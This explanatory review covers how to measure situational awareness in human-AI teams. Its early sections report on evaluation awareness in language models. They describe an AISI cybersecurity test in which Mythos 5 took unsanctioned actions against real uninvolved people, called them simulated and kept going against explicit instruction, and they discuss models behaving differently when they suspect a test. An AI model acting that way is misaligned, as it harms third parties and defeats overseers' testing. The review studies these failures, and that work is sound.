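A more basic limitation of asking, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), is that a correct answer doesn't show that the model recognised the test while doing the original task. The second method is to read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a developer publishes with a new model), in which the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training.

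A model's written reasoning can leave things out, however. Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model has significant evaluation awareness and doesn't always put it into words. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave the same model simulated cybersecurity tasks that actually tested its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to what its developers and users intend. The model's reasoning mentioned that the task might be an alignment test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the task was for, it said that testing alignment was at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. The 2% may be too low because the model didn't write down every suspicion, and the 45% may be too high because the question prompted it to think about the purpose.

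Studies also differ in which remarks they count as evaluation awareness. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, includes comments about a "sandbox" or simulated environment. Järviniemi and colleagues record suspicions of a simulation separately from suspicions of an alignment test. In 89% of their runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fake. An agent could believe that its servers are simulated without suspecting that anyone is testing whether it follows rules, so the two studies' percentages aren't comparable.

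The third method uses trained probes, the small programs that read a fact from a model's internal numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) started with 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said that the model was talking to a real user, and the other said that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They took the average difference between the model's internal numbers for the two as a direction that they could look for in other prompts. In all six open models, this direction separated real chats from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best point in the model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness.

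The probe's reading of a prompt barely correlated with what the model then wrote. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because nearly all the outputs scored zero and all the prompts in that comparison came from one test. Strengthening the test-like direction inside the models made some of them say more often that they were in a test, so the direction seems to have some effect on what they report.

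Probes may also partly detect what kind of text the model is reading. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B that had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length. In four tests of deception, the probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as test-like. But it tended to misclassify real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems.

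### Whether recognising a test changes what a model does

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning about being evaluated changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment where adding or removing such reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly, and another where it had at most small effects on the answers of open models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a possible explanation: recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. If so, a high AUROC would show only that a model can recognise a test.

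Anthropic tested how recognising a test affects Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour by suppressing the internal signals associated with that recognition. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had little effect on most other measures. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. But the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would also suspect a test when a real user asked for something harmful.

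Evaluators already treat the problem as serious. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it thinks someone is checking, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences. A rehearsal could therefore make the migration agent look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

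### When the question gives the test away

Nguyen and colleagues point out that asking a model a question such as "Does this look like a test?" can itself make it aware that it is being tested. They compare this with psychology experiments where people behave differently because they know researchers are studying them. Sarter and Woods similarly worried that a question during a freeze draws a person's attention to something they had overlooked.

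Probing an agent differs from freezing a SAGAT simulation in three ways. First, people in a SAGAT study already know they are being studied, because they have agreed to take part and practised the freezes. A question about a fuel pump may remind them of the pump, but it tells them nothing new about why they are there. The same kind of question could give an agent its first clue that its servers aren't real.

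Second, asking an agent whether it is in a test makes the answer at least partly "yes", whereas asking about a fuel pump doesn't switch the pump on. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by asking about a finished transcript. They also use AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a question leads a model to score every transcript as more likely to be an evaluation, so that a real transcript's score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and an evaluation's from 0.6 to 0.8. The AUROC doesn't change because the evaluation still ranks higher. But if the question mainly raised the scores of ambiguous real transcripts, some would move above evaluations and the AUROC would fall.

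The third difference helps the tester. A person remembers being asked a question, but a tester can ask a copy of an agent instead, so the original never receives the question.

An agent may suspect a test even if nobody asks it about one. Suppose the company restarts 20 perfect copies for every real migration. An agent that knew this could reason that 20 out of 21 agents in its position are copies, so it is probably a copy. But the original would have the same evidence and reach the same conclusion, so the copies' behaviour would still be a good guide to the original's. Predictions based on the copies are more likely to fail when the two settings differ, for example if the test server has "test" in its name or has no customer traffic.

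A tester can check for this by changing one such cue, for example by giving half the copies a server name from the live system. If those copies switch traffic early much more or less often than the rest, the name is affecting their decisions, and the rehearsal is a poor guide to how the model will behave in the live system.

### A replay in which answers and conduct disagreed

In the example of the 20 copies, the original agent wrongly believes it is in a rehearsal. Something similar happened in July 2026 during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), models took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the test, although no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions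 in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, the model described the people it was acting against as simulated.

Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute replayed that run in October without internet access. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and had no part in the test. In some replays, the model continued the task. In others, the researchers asked it about the person and about what the test allowed.

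With about four additions, the model answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the test's limits. But it continued in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added an explicit instruction not to act against the person, the model still acted against them in 3 of 25 replays. A tester who had only asked the model questions would have thought it much safer than it was.

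One explanation is that the question made the model consider something it otherwise ignored, much as the booking agents in *SEAM* sometimes used a fact only after being asked whether to stop. The models that continued reasoned explicitly about real harm in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model.

Järviniemi and colleagues favour a different explanation for Mythos 5, that its reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it finish the task. When they asked whether the person was real, it often took details as signs of a simulation even though they would fit a real person equally well. They found no clearly bad arguments that the person was real. Both explanations could be true, and the researchers had no information about the model's training that would help tell them apart.

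Six of the seven models in the replay often showed a similar mismatch between their answers and their actions, but the size of the mismatch depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the mismatch was clear in only three models. The replay covers only cybersecurity tasks, and the model worked from an edited summary instead of its full history. It is still strong evidence against using an agent's answers about harm to predict what it will do, because the researchers measured both from the same starting point.

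The institute also ran 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 took the most serious kind of unsanctioned action in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the difference comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. They recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, since models sometimes do this in real use too.

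### Self-knowledge or familiar text

A model could pass many of these tests without knowing much about itself. It may recognise a public benchmark because it saw the questions in training, or say that it has no body because it has learned that AI models say so. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, consider this the central problem with the evidence. They assessed six studies, covering models up to mid-2025, and judged the overall case for situational awareness "weakly implausible". Three studies counted against it, two gave weak support, and they thought the sixth was too flawed to support much.

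That verdict depends heavily on how strictly they scored the studies. It becomes "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. Situational awareness was the only one of the eight properties they assessed whose verdict changed between implausible and plausible.

Some evidence supports their concern. Heidari and colleagues found that two models could tell test prompts from real chats before any training as assistants. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that the two kinds of prompt look different, which a model can do without any idea of what it is. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of AI agents in general, which also suggests that apparent self-knowledge can be general knowledge about AI.

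If the migration agent recognises a rehearsal because it has seen similar ones in training, and then behaves better, the rehearsal still misleads the tester, whether or not the agent has any self-knowledge. But the source of the recognition affects how widely the problem applies. An agent that relies on memory should have more trouble recognising a new rehearsal built from the company's own records.

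The other objection is that these tests may largely measure general ability. Uuk and colleagues note that SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. A model needs general knowledge and careful reading to work out its situation, so some correlation is expected. The correlation makes SAD harder to interpret, but it isn't evidence that models lack situational awareness.

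Li, Xu and colleagues argue that awareness is a distinct capability. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which had nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but whose awareness scores reportedly differed by 24.2. That figure is presumably a percentage, since only 20.3 points separate the best and worst of all 18 models, and the gap would then be roughly 12 to 16 points. It is also the largest gap they found between models with similar ratings. Because it is a gap in the total score for all 15 functions, it is weak evidence about stage judgement in particular.

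A more convincing test would ask about facts that an agent couldn't get from training or general ability. A company could ask its agent which permissions it currently has, or which tools it has lost since the last session, and check the answers against the system's records. It could then change a permission and see whether the agent changes its plan. An agent that had only learned how AI models usually describe themselves would have to check its own permissions and tools to answer correctly.

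## Measuring awareness shared between people and AI teammates

A company could test its operator and its agent separately, find that both score well, and still not know whether together they understand the migration well enough. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research needs, follows Endsley in distinguishing team awareness from shared awareness. Team awareness is how fully each member knows what they need to know for their own responsibilities. Shared awareness is how far members have the same understanding of the facts they both need.

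The agent needs to know which tables it has copied, and the operator needs to know whom to phone if customers can't log in. Neither needs the other's information, but both need to know whether the engineer has approved the comparison of the records. If the agent knows that approval is missing but the operator, who would have to stop the switch, does not, the team lacks awareness even though one of its members knows.

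Averaging awareness scores hides differences between team members. If an operator scores 100% on the required knowledge and an agent scores 50%, their average is 75%, the same as if both had scored 75%. Reporting each member's score, or at least the lower one, is safer.

The National Academies list three kinds of knowledge that a person and an AI teammate need to keep up to date: the state of the work (including who is currently responsible for what), the state of the other teammate, and their own capabilities. For example, the migration agent would need to know whether the operator is at the screen and which repairs it can't do itself. The National Academies expect mismatches because people and AI systems get their information from different sources and interpret it differently. The report leaves open how much the two need to share and how the agent's greater speed affects this.

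### Scoring a shared question

The usual way to measure shared awareness is to freeze the task, as in SAGAT, ask both teammates the same question, and compare their answers with the facts and with each other. For example, the question might be "Whose records are still missing?" and the right answer "active customers". *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams* (Saner, Bolstad and colleagues, 2009) uses five possible outcomes that Debra Jones and Endsley listed in 2002.

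| Operator's answer | Agent's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Active customers | Active customers | Both right |
| Active customers | Inactive customers | Only the operator is right |
| Inactive customers | Active customers | Only the agent is right |
| Inactive customers | Inactive customers | Both wrong in the same way |
| Inactive customers | Test accounts | Both wrong, differently |

Jones and Endsley describe the fourth outcome as shared but inaccurate awareness. Saner and colleagues count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate. Under either definition, a tester should record this outcome separately, because the operator and the agent can't discover that something is wrong by comparing answers, as they could in the other three cases with a mistake.

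Teammates are more likely to make the same mistake when one gets most of its information from the other. If the agent wrongly assumes that the missing records belong to inactive customers and writes this in its status report, an operator who believes the report will make the same mistake.

Yes/no questions can't distinguish the last two outcomes, because two wrong answers always match. If a question has four options and the wrong ones are equally tempting, two people who go wrong independently will choose the same wrong answer about a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest that the mistakes have a common source.

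### Why two totals are not enough

Suppose the operator gets eight of ten shared questions right and the agent gets seven. If *a* and *b* are the two scores and *n* is the number of questions, the number that both got right is at least *a* + *b* − *n* and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. In this example, it is between five and seven.

| | Least overlap | Most overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 5 | 7 |
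| Only the operator right | 3 | 1 |
| Only the agent right | 2 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 2 |

More overlap isn't always safer. With the least overlap, the operator and the agent know all ten answers between them and disagree on five questions, so talking could correct every mistake. With the most overlap, they both get two questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answers, they agree on nine of the ten questions and would have little reason to check those two.

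Some published formulas lose this information. Saner and colleagues calculate how similar two people's scores are as

similarity = 1 − |*p*₁ − *p*₂| / (*p*₁ + *p*₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions they got right, and the result is zero if both proportions are zero. Applied to the totals above, this gives 1 − 0.1/1.5, or 0.93, whatever the overlap. Two people who each got only 10% right would have a perfect similarity of 1. But if a tester applies the formula to each right-or-wrong answer and then averages, it gives exactly the share of questions that both got right, which is 0.5 or 0.7 here.

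Saner and colleagues did something in between when they studied 17 people in a military rescue exercise, pausing it 15 times to ask seven questions. Most questions covered several rescue incidents at once, so two people could each be right about a different half of the incidents and still count as perfectly similar on that question. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, pairs scored higher on shared awareness the further they were from the exercise's central coordinating team. This may partly be because those pairs were about equally accurate, rather than because they knew the same things.

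A more useful idea from the same study is a penalty for believing in things that don't exist. Saner and colleagues first asked how many incidents there were, then reduced a person's score on the other questions in proportion to the error. Someone who reported four incidents when there were three had their score multiplied by 0.67. The same correction would suit an agent that reports a nonexistent failed batch, since probes about real batches wouldn't reveal the invented one.

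Researchers often measure awareness in larger teams by counting how many members assess the situation correctly. *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat* (Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues, 2021) scored 15 teams of four fighter pilots this way. After each simulated mission, an instructor interviewed the pilots using a recording of it and judged whether each had correctly perceived, understood and anticipated the relevant facts. The team's score was the average number of pilots who were right, from 0 to 4. Teams scored 3.54 when a data link shared information between the aircraft and a ground controller, and 1.72 when the pilots had only the radio. Without the data link, average losses rose from 0.40 aircraft to 0.97.

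Without the data link, the average was 2.71 for perception but exactly zero for projection. Losing the machine's updates seems to have hurt projection most, though a zero for every team is surprising and may partly reflect how the instructors scored it. The instructors also gave their scores after the mission, when they knew how it had gone.

Mansikka and colleagues found that raising low awareness reduced losses more than raising awareness that was already high. They suggest that this is why earlier studies, which looked for a straight-line relationship, found only weak links between awareness and performance. That could be right, but a team can't lose fewer than zero aircraft, so the improvement had to level off at some point. For the operator and the agent, with eight and seven correct answers out of ten, this kind of score would be (8 + 7)/10, or 1.5 out of 2, whether they both got the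 same five, six or seven questions right. A company should therefore keep the answers to individual questions, whichever summary it reports.

### Watching a team deal with a disruption

Even complete answers from both members don't show whether a fact one of them knows will reach the other in time, so some researchers measure coordination. In 2006 Jamie Gorman, Nancy Cooke and a colleague described one such method, Coordinated Awareness of Situation by Teams (CAST), based on military incidents in which teams had lost track of what was happening. They regard a team's awareness as the activity of coordinating what its members perceive and how they act.

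In CAST, a tester introduces a disruption, called a roadblock, and observers record who notices it, who tells whom, and whether the team gets past it. In a rehearsal of the migration, the tester could make the comparison fail for one batch of records and put the error only in a log that the agent reads.

| What observers record | A good result in the rehearsal |
|---|---|
| Who notices | The agent finds the error within a few minutes |
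| Who tells whom | It tells the operator, who alone can postpone the opening |
| Whether the team gets past it | Traffic stays on the old server until someone repairs the batch |

A team gets no extra credit for telling more people, because the method counts only actions by the members needed to solve the problem. If the agent can safely repair the batch by itself in ten seconds, waking the operator would be poor coordination. The tester therefore still has to determine beforehand who needs to know what.

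CAST doesn't interrupt anyone with questions, but Mansikka and colleagues point out that it can't assess a team during normal operations. Its results can also reflect things other than awareness, such as whether the operator has permission to stop the switch, so the tester should report noticing, telling and overcoming separately.

A disruption can also fail as a test because the team doesn't notice it. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes an experiment in which the researchers cut some of the links between members of three-person teams that communicated by text. The teams mostly didn't notice, because people are used to waiting for replies to typed messages. The researchers didn't report the awareness results. An operator might similarly mistake an agent's silence for steady work.

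Other measures follow a team continuously and don't need a disruption. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, by David Grimm and colleagues, uses entropy, which is higher when a team is reorganising itself and lower when it has settled into a stable pattern. A company could look for changes in entropy in the messages between operator and agent. A rise after the copy stalls would suggest that the two had changed how they work together, but it wouldn't show whether the change was good.

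### Drone teams with a synthetic pilot

The experiments by Cooke, Mustafa Demir and Nathan McNeese are a good test of these ideas because one teammate was a computer program. Each team flew a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot controlled the drone, and a photographer operated the camera. At each target, the navigator had to give the pilot information, the pilot and photographer had to negotiate a height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

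The researchers can calculate a coordination score from the times of these three events:

score = (time of feedback − time of information) / (time of feedback − time of negotiation).

If the information arrives at minute 0, the negotiation happens at minute 2 and the feedback comes at minute 5, the score is 5/3, or about 1.7. In an earlier experiment with all-human teams, those that typed had lower scores than those that spoke, but their performance did not differ significantly. Cooke and colleagues therefore say only that the two groups coordinated differently.

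Their main experiment compared 30 teams over five missions. In ten teams, the pilot was a computer model of human thinking that could read and write text messages. In another ten, it was a participant new to the task. In the last ten, it was an experimenter who knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and sharing information at the right moments.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
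|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Team's score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of teamwork, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates to teammates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The synthetic pilot flew worse than the novices, yet its teams' overall scores did not differ significantly from those of the novices' teams. A tester who knew only the pilots' scores would have expected a clear gap between the teams. However, the comparison slightly favors the synthetic pilot because the researchers used statistical estimates to replace the scores from four missions in which it stopped responding to its teammates.

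To measure awareness, the researchers introduced roadblocks, such as a new target in the middle of a mission. The odds of getting past a roadblock were about 4.2 times as high for teams with an expert pilot as for teams with a novice. Teams with the synthetic pilot did somewhat worse than the novices' teams, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If the novices' teams had got past half of their roadblocks, the expert's teams would have got past about 81% and the synthetic pilot's about 38%.

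These results closely match the performance scores, but that is weak evidence that awareness improves performance. A team that photographs an unexpected target gets past a roadblock and probably also raises its performance score, so the two measures overlap.

The messages may help explain the results. Researchers distinguish pushing information (offering it before anyone asks) from pulling it (asking for it). *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes effective communication in these drone teams as anticipating what information others need and pushing it to them. Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the synthetic pilot pulled information more than they pushed it.

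The study's own counts don't fit that description very well. Teams with the synthetic pilot sent the fewest status updates and repeated requests more often, but they also asked fewer questions about each other's status, at about 5.5 in the first mission compared with 14.2 in the novices' teams. Their questions didn't decline with practice, while the novices' teams asked only 7.4 by the last mission. So the human-only teams seem to have learned what their teammates needed, while the mixed teams seem to have communicated less from the start and not learned much.

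The expert pilot's results suggest that one member who sends the right message at the right time can improve a whole team, and an AI agent could perhaps fill that role. But the experimenters also knew the task better than anyone else, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from their messages.

This synthetic pilot is much more limited than current agents. Its teammates had to write to it using a template because it couldn't parse everything people might type. An agent built on a language model doesn't have this limitation, so the amount and kind of communication would probably be quite different today. The experimental design should still work. For the migration, it would mean comparing the agent's rehearsals with those of a novice and an experienced database engineer, each working with the same kind of operator.

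People's expectations also affect how they communicate. In a separate experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of 20 teams that their pilot was a computer, although all the pilots were human. Those teams rated the pilot higher as a teammate and made more suggestions to each other (696 compared with 511), but the difference in suggestions wasn't statistically significant. When the researchers later asked whether they had suspected the pilot was human, 90% said yes, though the question may have led them to say so.

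### Awareness as a property of the whole system

The distributed view of Stanton, Salmon and others goes further than CAST and includes tools as well as people in the team's awareness. According to *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), this view holds that members' understandings of the situation must be compatible but don't have to be the same, and that each member must pass on information the next can use.

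For example, a record count that has stopped rising might mean "restart the copy" to the agent and "warn the sales team" to the operator. They would give different answers to a shared probe about what the count means. On the distributed view, this difference is not a problem as long as the count reaches both of them and each does their part.

This is a reasonable objection to treating every difference between operator and agent as a failure. Endsley's definition partly addresses it, because shared awareness includes only what both need to know. But it can be hard to decide whether two people need the same understanding of a fact or just compatible ones, and the answer may change during the night. If the agent can switch traffic without asking, the operator has to understand what the missing records mean for that decision as well as for the sales team.

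Gao and colleagues' own framework, which they call ATSA, combines the two approaches. In it, the person and the AI each go through a cycle in which their understanding guides their actions and the results change their understanding. The team goes through the same kind of cycle, forming a common understanding of its members, task and communication, using this to decide who does what, and acting on the world. Information passes between the individual cycles and the team's cycle.

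They illustrate this with a self-driving car that detects a hazard while the driver is watching a film. The car warns the driver with lights and sounds, but the driver is paying attention to the film, so the car's understanding doesn't become the team's. A test of the car alone would show that it had detected the hazard and given a warning.

From this they conclude that a team's awareness emerges at the level of the system, and that researchers can't measure it by measuring individual components separately. They recommend measuring it while the team works. They also argue that more individual awareness isn't always better, since a member in a supporting role may benefit from knowing less, which saves time and attention.

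The evidence supports part of this claim. Scores of eight and seven don't show how much the operator and agent have in common, and the drone pilots' scores didn't predict their teams' scores. But the information about what the operator and agent have in common is lost by adding up the answers, not by asking each member separately. Their separate answers to each question show where they agree. Gao and colleagues themselves suggest CAST and a version of SAGAT extended to teams, and SAGAT collects individuals' answers. Their paper proposes a framework and reports no experiment, so it is too early to say whether a measure of the whole team would predict performance better.

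### Finding out who is mistaken

The main reason to keep individual scores is that a team-level result doesn't show what to repair. Suppose the team fails the rehearsal with the broken batch, and traffic moves at four o'clock with records missing. If the agent never read the log, or read the error but didn't tell the operator, the company would need to change the agent's instructions. If the agent sent a message that the operator didn't read, the company would need to change the alert. If the operator read the message but thought the batch contained only test accounts, the company would need to change the operator's training or the wording of the message.

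CAST's record of who told whom can distinguish some of these. It can't distinguish an agent that missed the error from one that noticed it and thought it unimportant, because both stay silent. An individual probe can help tell them apart. *Modeling and Measuring Situation Awareness in Individuals and Teams*, a chapter by Gonzalez, Saner and colleagues, including Endsley, similarly argues that researchers need to combine individual and team factors. Salmon et al., on the other side of the debate, reached a compatible conclusion in *Situation awareness measurement*. They reviewed 17 measures, judged them inadequate for military command-and-control settings, and recommended using several different kinds together.

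The National Academies are more optimistic and consider existing measures well enough developed to use in human–AI teams. They base this view on Endsley's work, which draws mostly on research about teams of people. In a mixed team, the tester can ask a copy of the agent the probe questions without affecting the original, but asking the operator "Has any batch failed?" could prompt them to check the log.

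One solution is to run the rehearsal with several operators and introduce the same disruption each time. In half of the runs, the tester lets the team continue and records how it copes, to measure how often teams get past the problem. In the others, the tester freezes the rehearsal soon after the disruption, questions the operator and a copy of the agent to find out what each knows at that point, and then ends the run. If most operators in the frozen runs don't know about the failed batch but most copies of the agent do, the company should look first at how the agent reports errors.

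## Calculating whether operator and agent expect the same future

An operator and an agent can know the same facts at two o'clock and still expect different things to happen by eight. Lou and colleagues define projection congruence as the degree to which a person and an AI anticipate comparable futures and give similar weight to competing objectives over time. Agreement about the future doesn't guarantee agreement about objectives, or vice versa. The operator might correctly expect the agent to switch traffic early but think that's a terrible idea, or the two might want the same outcome but disagree about whether it will happen.

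Lou and colleagues argue that researchers should compare distributions (the probabilities each side gives to all possible futures) instead of only the future each side considers most likely. Suppose the operator gives a 55% chance that the agent will wait for approval and a 45% chance that it will switch early, while the agent gives 95% and 5%. If a tester asked for a single prediction, both would answer "wait", even though only the operator's forecast is a strong reason for someone to stay at the screen.

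They leave the metric open, suggesting only that it could cover overlap in anticipated states and agreement on priorities. One advantage of comparing forecasts is that the operator and agent don't have to think alike. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) points out that it is still unclear how people and machines could share a mental model, since no robotic system has a workable one. But an operator and an agent can each estimate the probability of an early switch even if nothing inside the agent resembles the operator's mental model.

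### A procedure

A tester could calculate projection congruence with ordinary statistical tools:

1. Fix the moment of the forecast and how far ahead it looks.
2. List the possible futures, including "something else".
3. Ask the operator for the probability of each.
4. Ask copies of the agent for the same probabilities, and let other resumed copies continue to see what they do.
5. Ask both sides how much weight they give to each objective.
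6. Calculate the distance between the forecasts and the distance between the weights.
7. Repeat later in the night.

The operator should answer before seeing the agent's forecast, because otherwise they may simply repeat it.

The forecast must be for a time far enough ahead that nobody can answer by describing the present. In *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), two simulated partners, one standing in for a person and the other for a robot, predicted each other's actions. Their accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on average when only genuine anticipation counted than when describing the partner's current action also counted. If a partner is already walking down a hallway, "navigate" is an easy answer. An operator who sees the copy running and predicts that it will still be running in a minute has shown very little foresight.

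The operator and agent also need to choose from the same list of possible futures. In that experiment, the simulated person predicted the type of action more accurately than the robot in 11 of 16 comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the person having only nine types of action to choose from, while the robot had 14.

### The migration at two o'clock

Suppose the tester freezes the rehearsal at two o'clock and asks the operator which of several things the agent will do first by eight. After the operator answers, the tester restarts 20 copies of the agent.

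| What the agent does first | Operator's forecast | Share of the 20 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the records, then waits for approval | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Copies the records, then switches live traffic | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Rolls back to the old server | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Asks for help | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Something else | 0 | 0 |

The simplest measure of the difference is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

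distance = ½ (|0.7 − 0.2| + |0.1 − 0.6| + 0 + 0) = 0.5.

The distance ranges from 0 for identical forecasts to 1 for forecasts with no future in common. A distance of 0.5 means that half of the operator's probability would have to move to match the copies, in this case from waiting to switching.

A common alternative is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For each future, the tester averages the two probabilities *p* and *q* to get *m*, then calculates

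divergence = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*).

This divergence also runs from 0 to 1 when measured in bits, and is about 0.25 here. Suppose someone tosses a coin to choose one of the two forecasts and then draws a future from it. The divergence is how much information that future gives, on average, about which forecast was chosen.

The divergence is more sensitive than total variation distance to futures that one side has ruled out. If there are only two futures, forecasts of 45% and 55% for an early switch have a total variation distance of 0.1, and so do forecasts of 0% and 10%, but the divergence is about seven times as large for the second pair. This sensitivity is useful because an operator who has ruled out an early switch probably won't prepare for one.

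Neither measure reflects how much a difference matters to the company. The distance would also be 0.5 if the two sides disagreed only about whether the agent would wait for approval or ask for help, which would be fairly harmless. The tester should also report each side's probability for the most damaging future, which is 10% for one and 60% for the other here.

With only 20 copies, the agent's figures are rough. If 12 of 20 switch, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance of switching is about 0.36 to 0.81. Even the low end is well above the operator's 0.1, so the disagreement is almost certainly real. Small distances need more caution, because even if the agent's true chances exactly matched the operator's forecast, 20 copies would still show an average distance of about 0.12 by luck. None of the copies did "something else", but the true chance of a copy doing so could still be as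 high as 14%.

The weights need a separate calculation. Suppose the operator and the agent each assign weights that sum to 1 to finishing quickly, avoiding downtime for customers, and keeping costs low. The operator's weights are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and the agent's are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The distance between them is ½ (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4, and the largest difference is the agent's greater weight on speed.

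Some evidence supports keeping the two distances separate. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) tested four measures of how well a person's goals match an agent's. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of measures that rise and fall together, found two components: how similar the person's and agent's objectives and weights are, and how similar their choices of action are. These are close to the two parts of projection congruence, although choosing an action isn't the same as forecasting one.

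### Using the agent's own forecast

Lou and colleagues' definition is about what each side expects, so the agent's own statement fits it better than the behaviour of its copies. But the company cares about how the agent will behave, and agents often predict their own behaviour badly.

Suppose the agent assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four named futures. This statement is 0.1 from the operator's forecast but 0.4 from what the copies do. The operator and the agent have high congruence in the literal sense, but both are wrong about what the agent will do. A tester who relied on the statement would conclude that nothing needed fixing. The copies' behaviour can also mislead if they recognise the rehearsal, so it is best to report both comparisons.

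Even perfect agreement can go with a bad forecast. Suppose the agent's statement is identical to the operator's forecast, (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and the agent then switches traffic. The divergence between them is 0. The Brier score for several futures adds up the squared errors, so both sides score

0.7² + (0.1 − 1)² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 1.32

on a scale from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong future. Giving all four futures the same probability would have scored 0.75. One surprising night doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, but an average near 1.32 over many nights would. The tester therefore needs to report accuracy alongside congruence.

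When the agent's probabilities come from copies of the agent, their distance from the operator's probabilities mostly measures how accurately the operator predicts the agent, so congruence and prediction accuracy are largely the same measure. Congruence is most clearly a separate measure when the futures depend on something outside the agent that both the operator and the agent have to forecast, such as whether the remaining records arrive by eight.

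### What the agent thinks the operator expects

The tester can also ask a copy of the agent to estimate the operator's forecast. Suppose its estimate is (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1). That is 0.4 away from the operator's actual forecast but 0.1 away from what the agent's copies do. The agent seems to assume that the operator already expects roughly what it is about to do, so it has no reason to send a warning.

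If the agent had instead estimated (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), it could have foreseen the operator's surprise. The original comparison would still give a distance of 0.5, but the remedy would differ. An agent that misjudges the operator's expectations needs better information about what the operator has seen, while one that judges them correctly and still stays silent needs an instruction to report surprises, or a reason to follow the instruction it already has.

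*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) similarly argues that a robot can make its plans easy to read only if it can judge them from the viewpoint of an observer who may have a mistaken idea of the robot. The operator may also have beliefs about what the agent thinks they expect, and so on. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, avoid these extra layers by assuming that the person has no expectations about how the robot models them. It is probably sensible to stop there for the migration too, because each extra layer means more questions for an operator who already has several to answer.

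### Comparing mental models

Researchers have compared teammates' mental models for longer than they have compared their forecasts. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 23 studies covering about 1,500 teams. In the most detailed method, people rate how closely each pair of concepts is related. Eight concepts from the migration would require 28 ratings. A program called Pathfinder turns the ratings into a network of the most important links, and a statistic called C measures how similar two people's networks are. For example, an operator might connect "switch traffic" to "engineer's approval", while an agent connects it to "morning deadline". In simpler methods, people arrange concepts on a map or rate statements on a scale.

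| How researchers elicited the mental models | Correlation of similarity with teamwork | Correlation of similarity with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rating how related pairs of concepts are | 0.27 | 0.23 |
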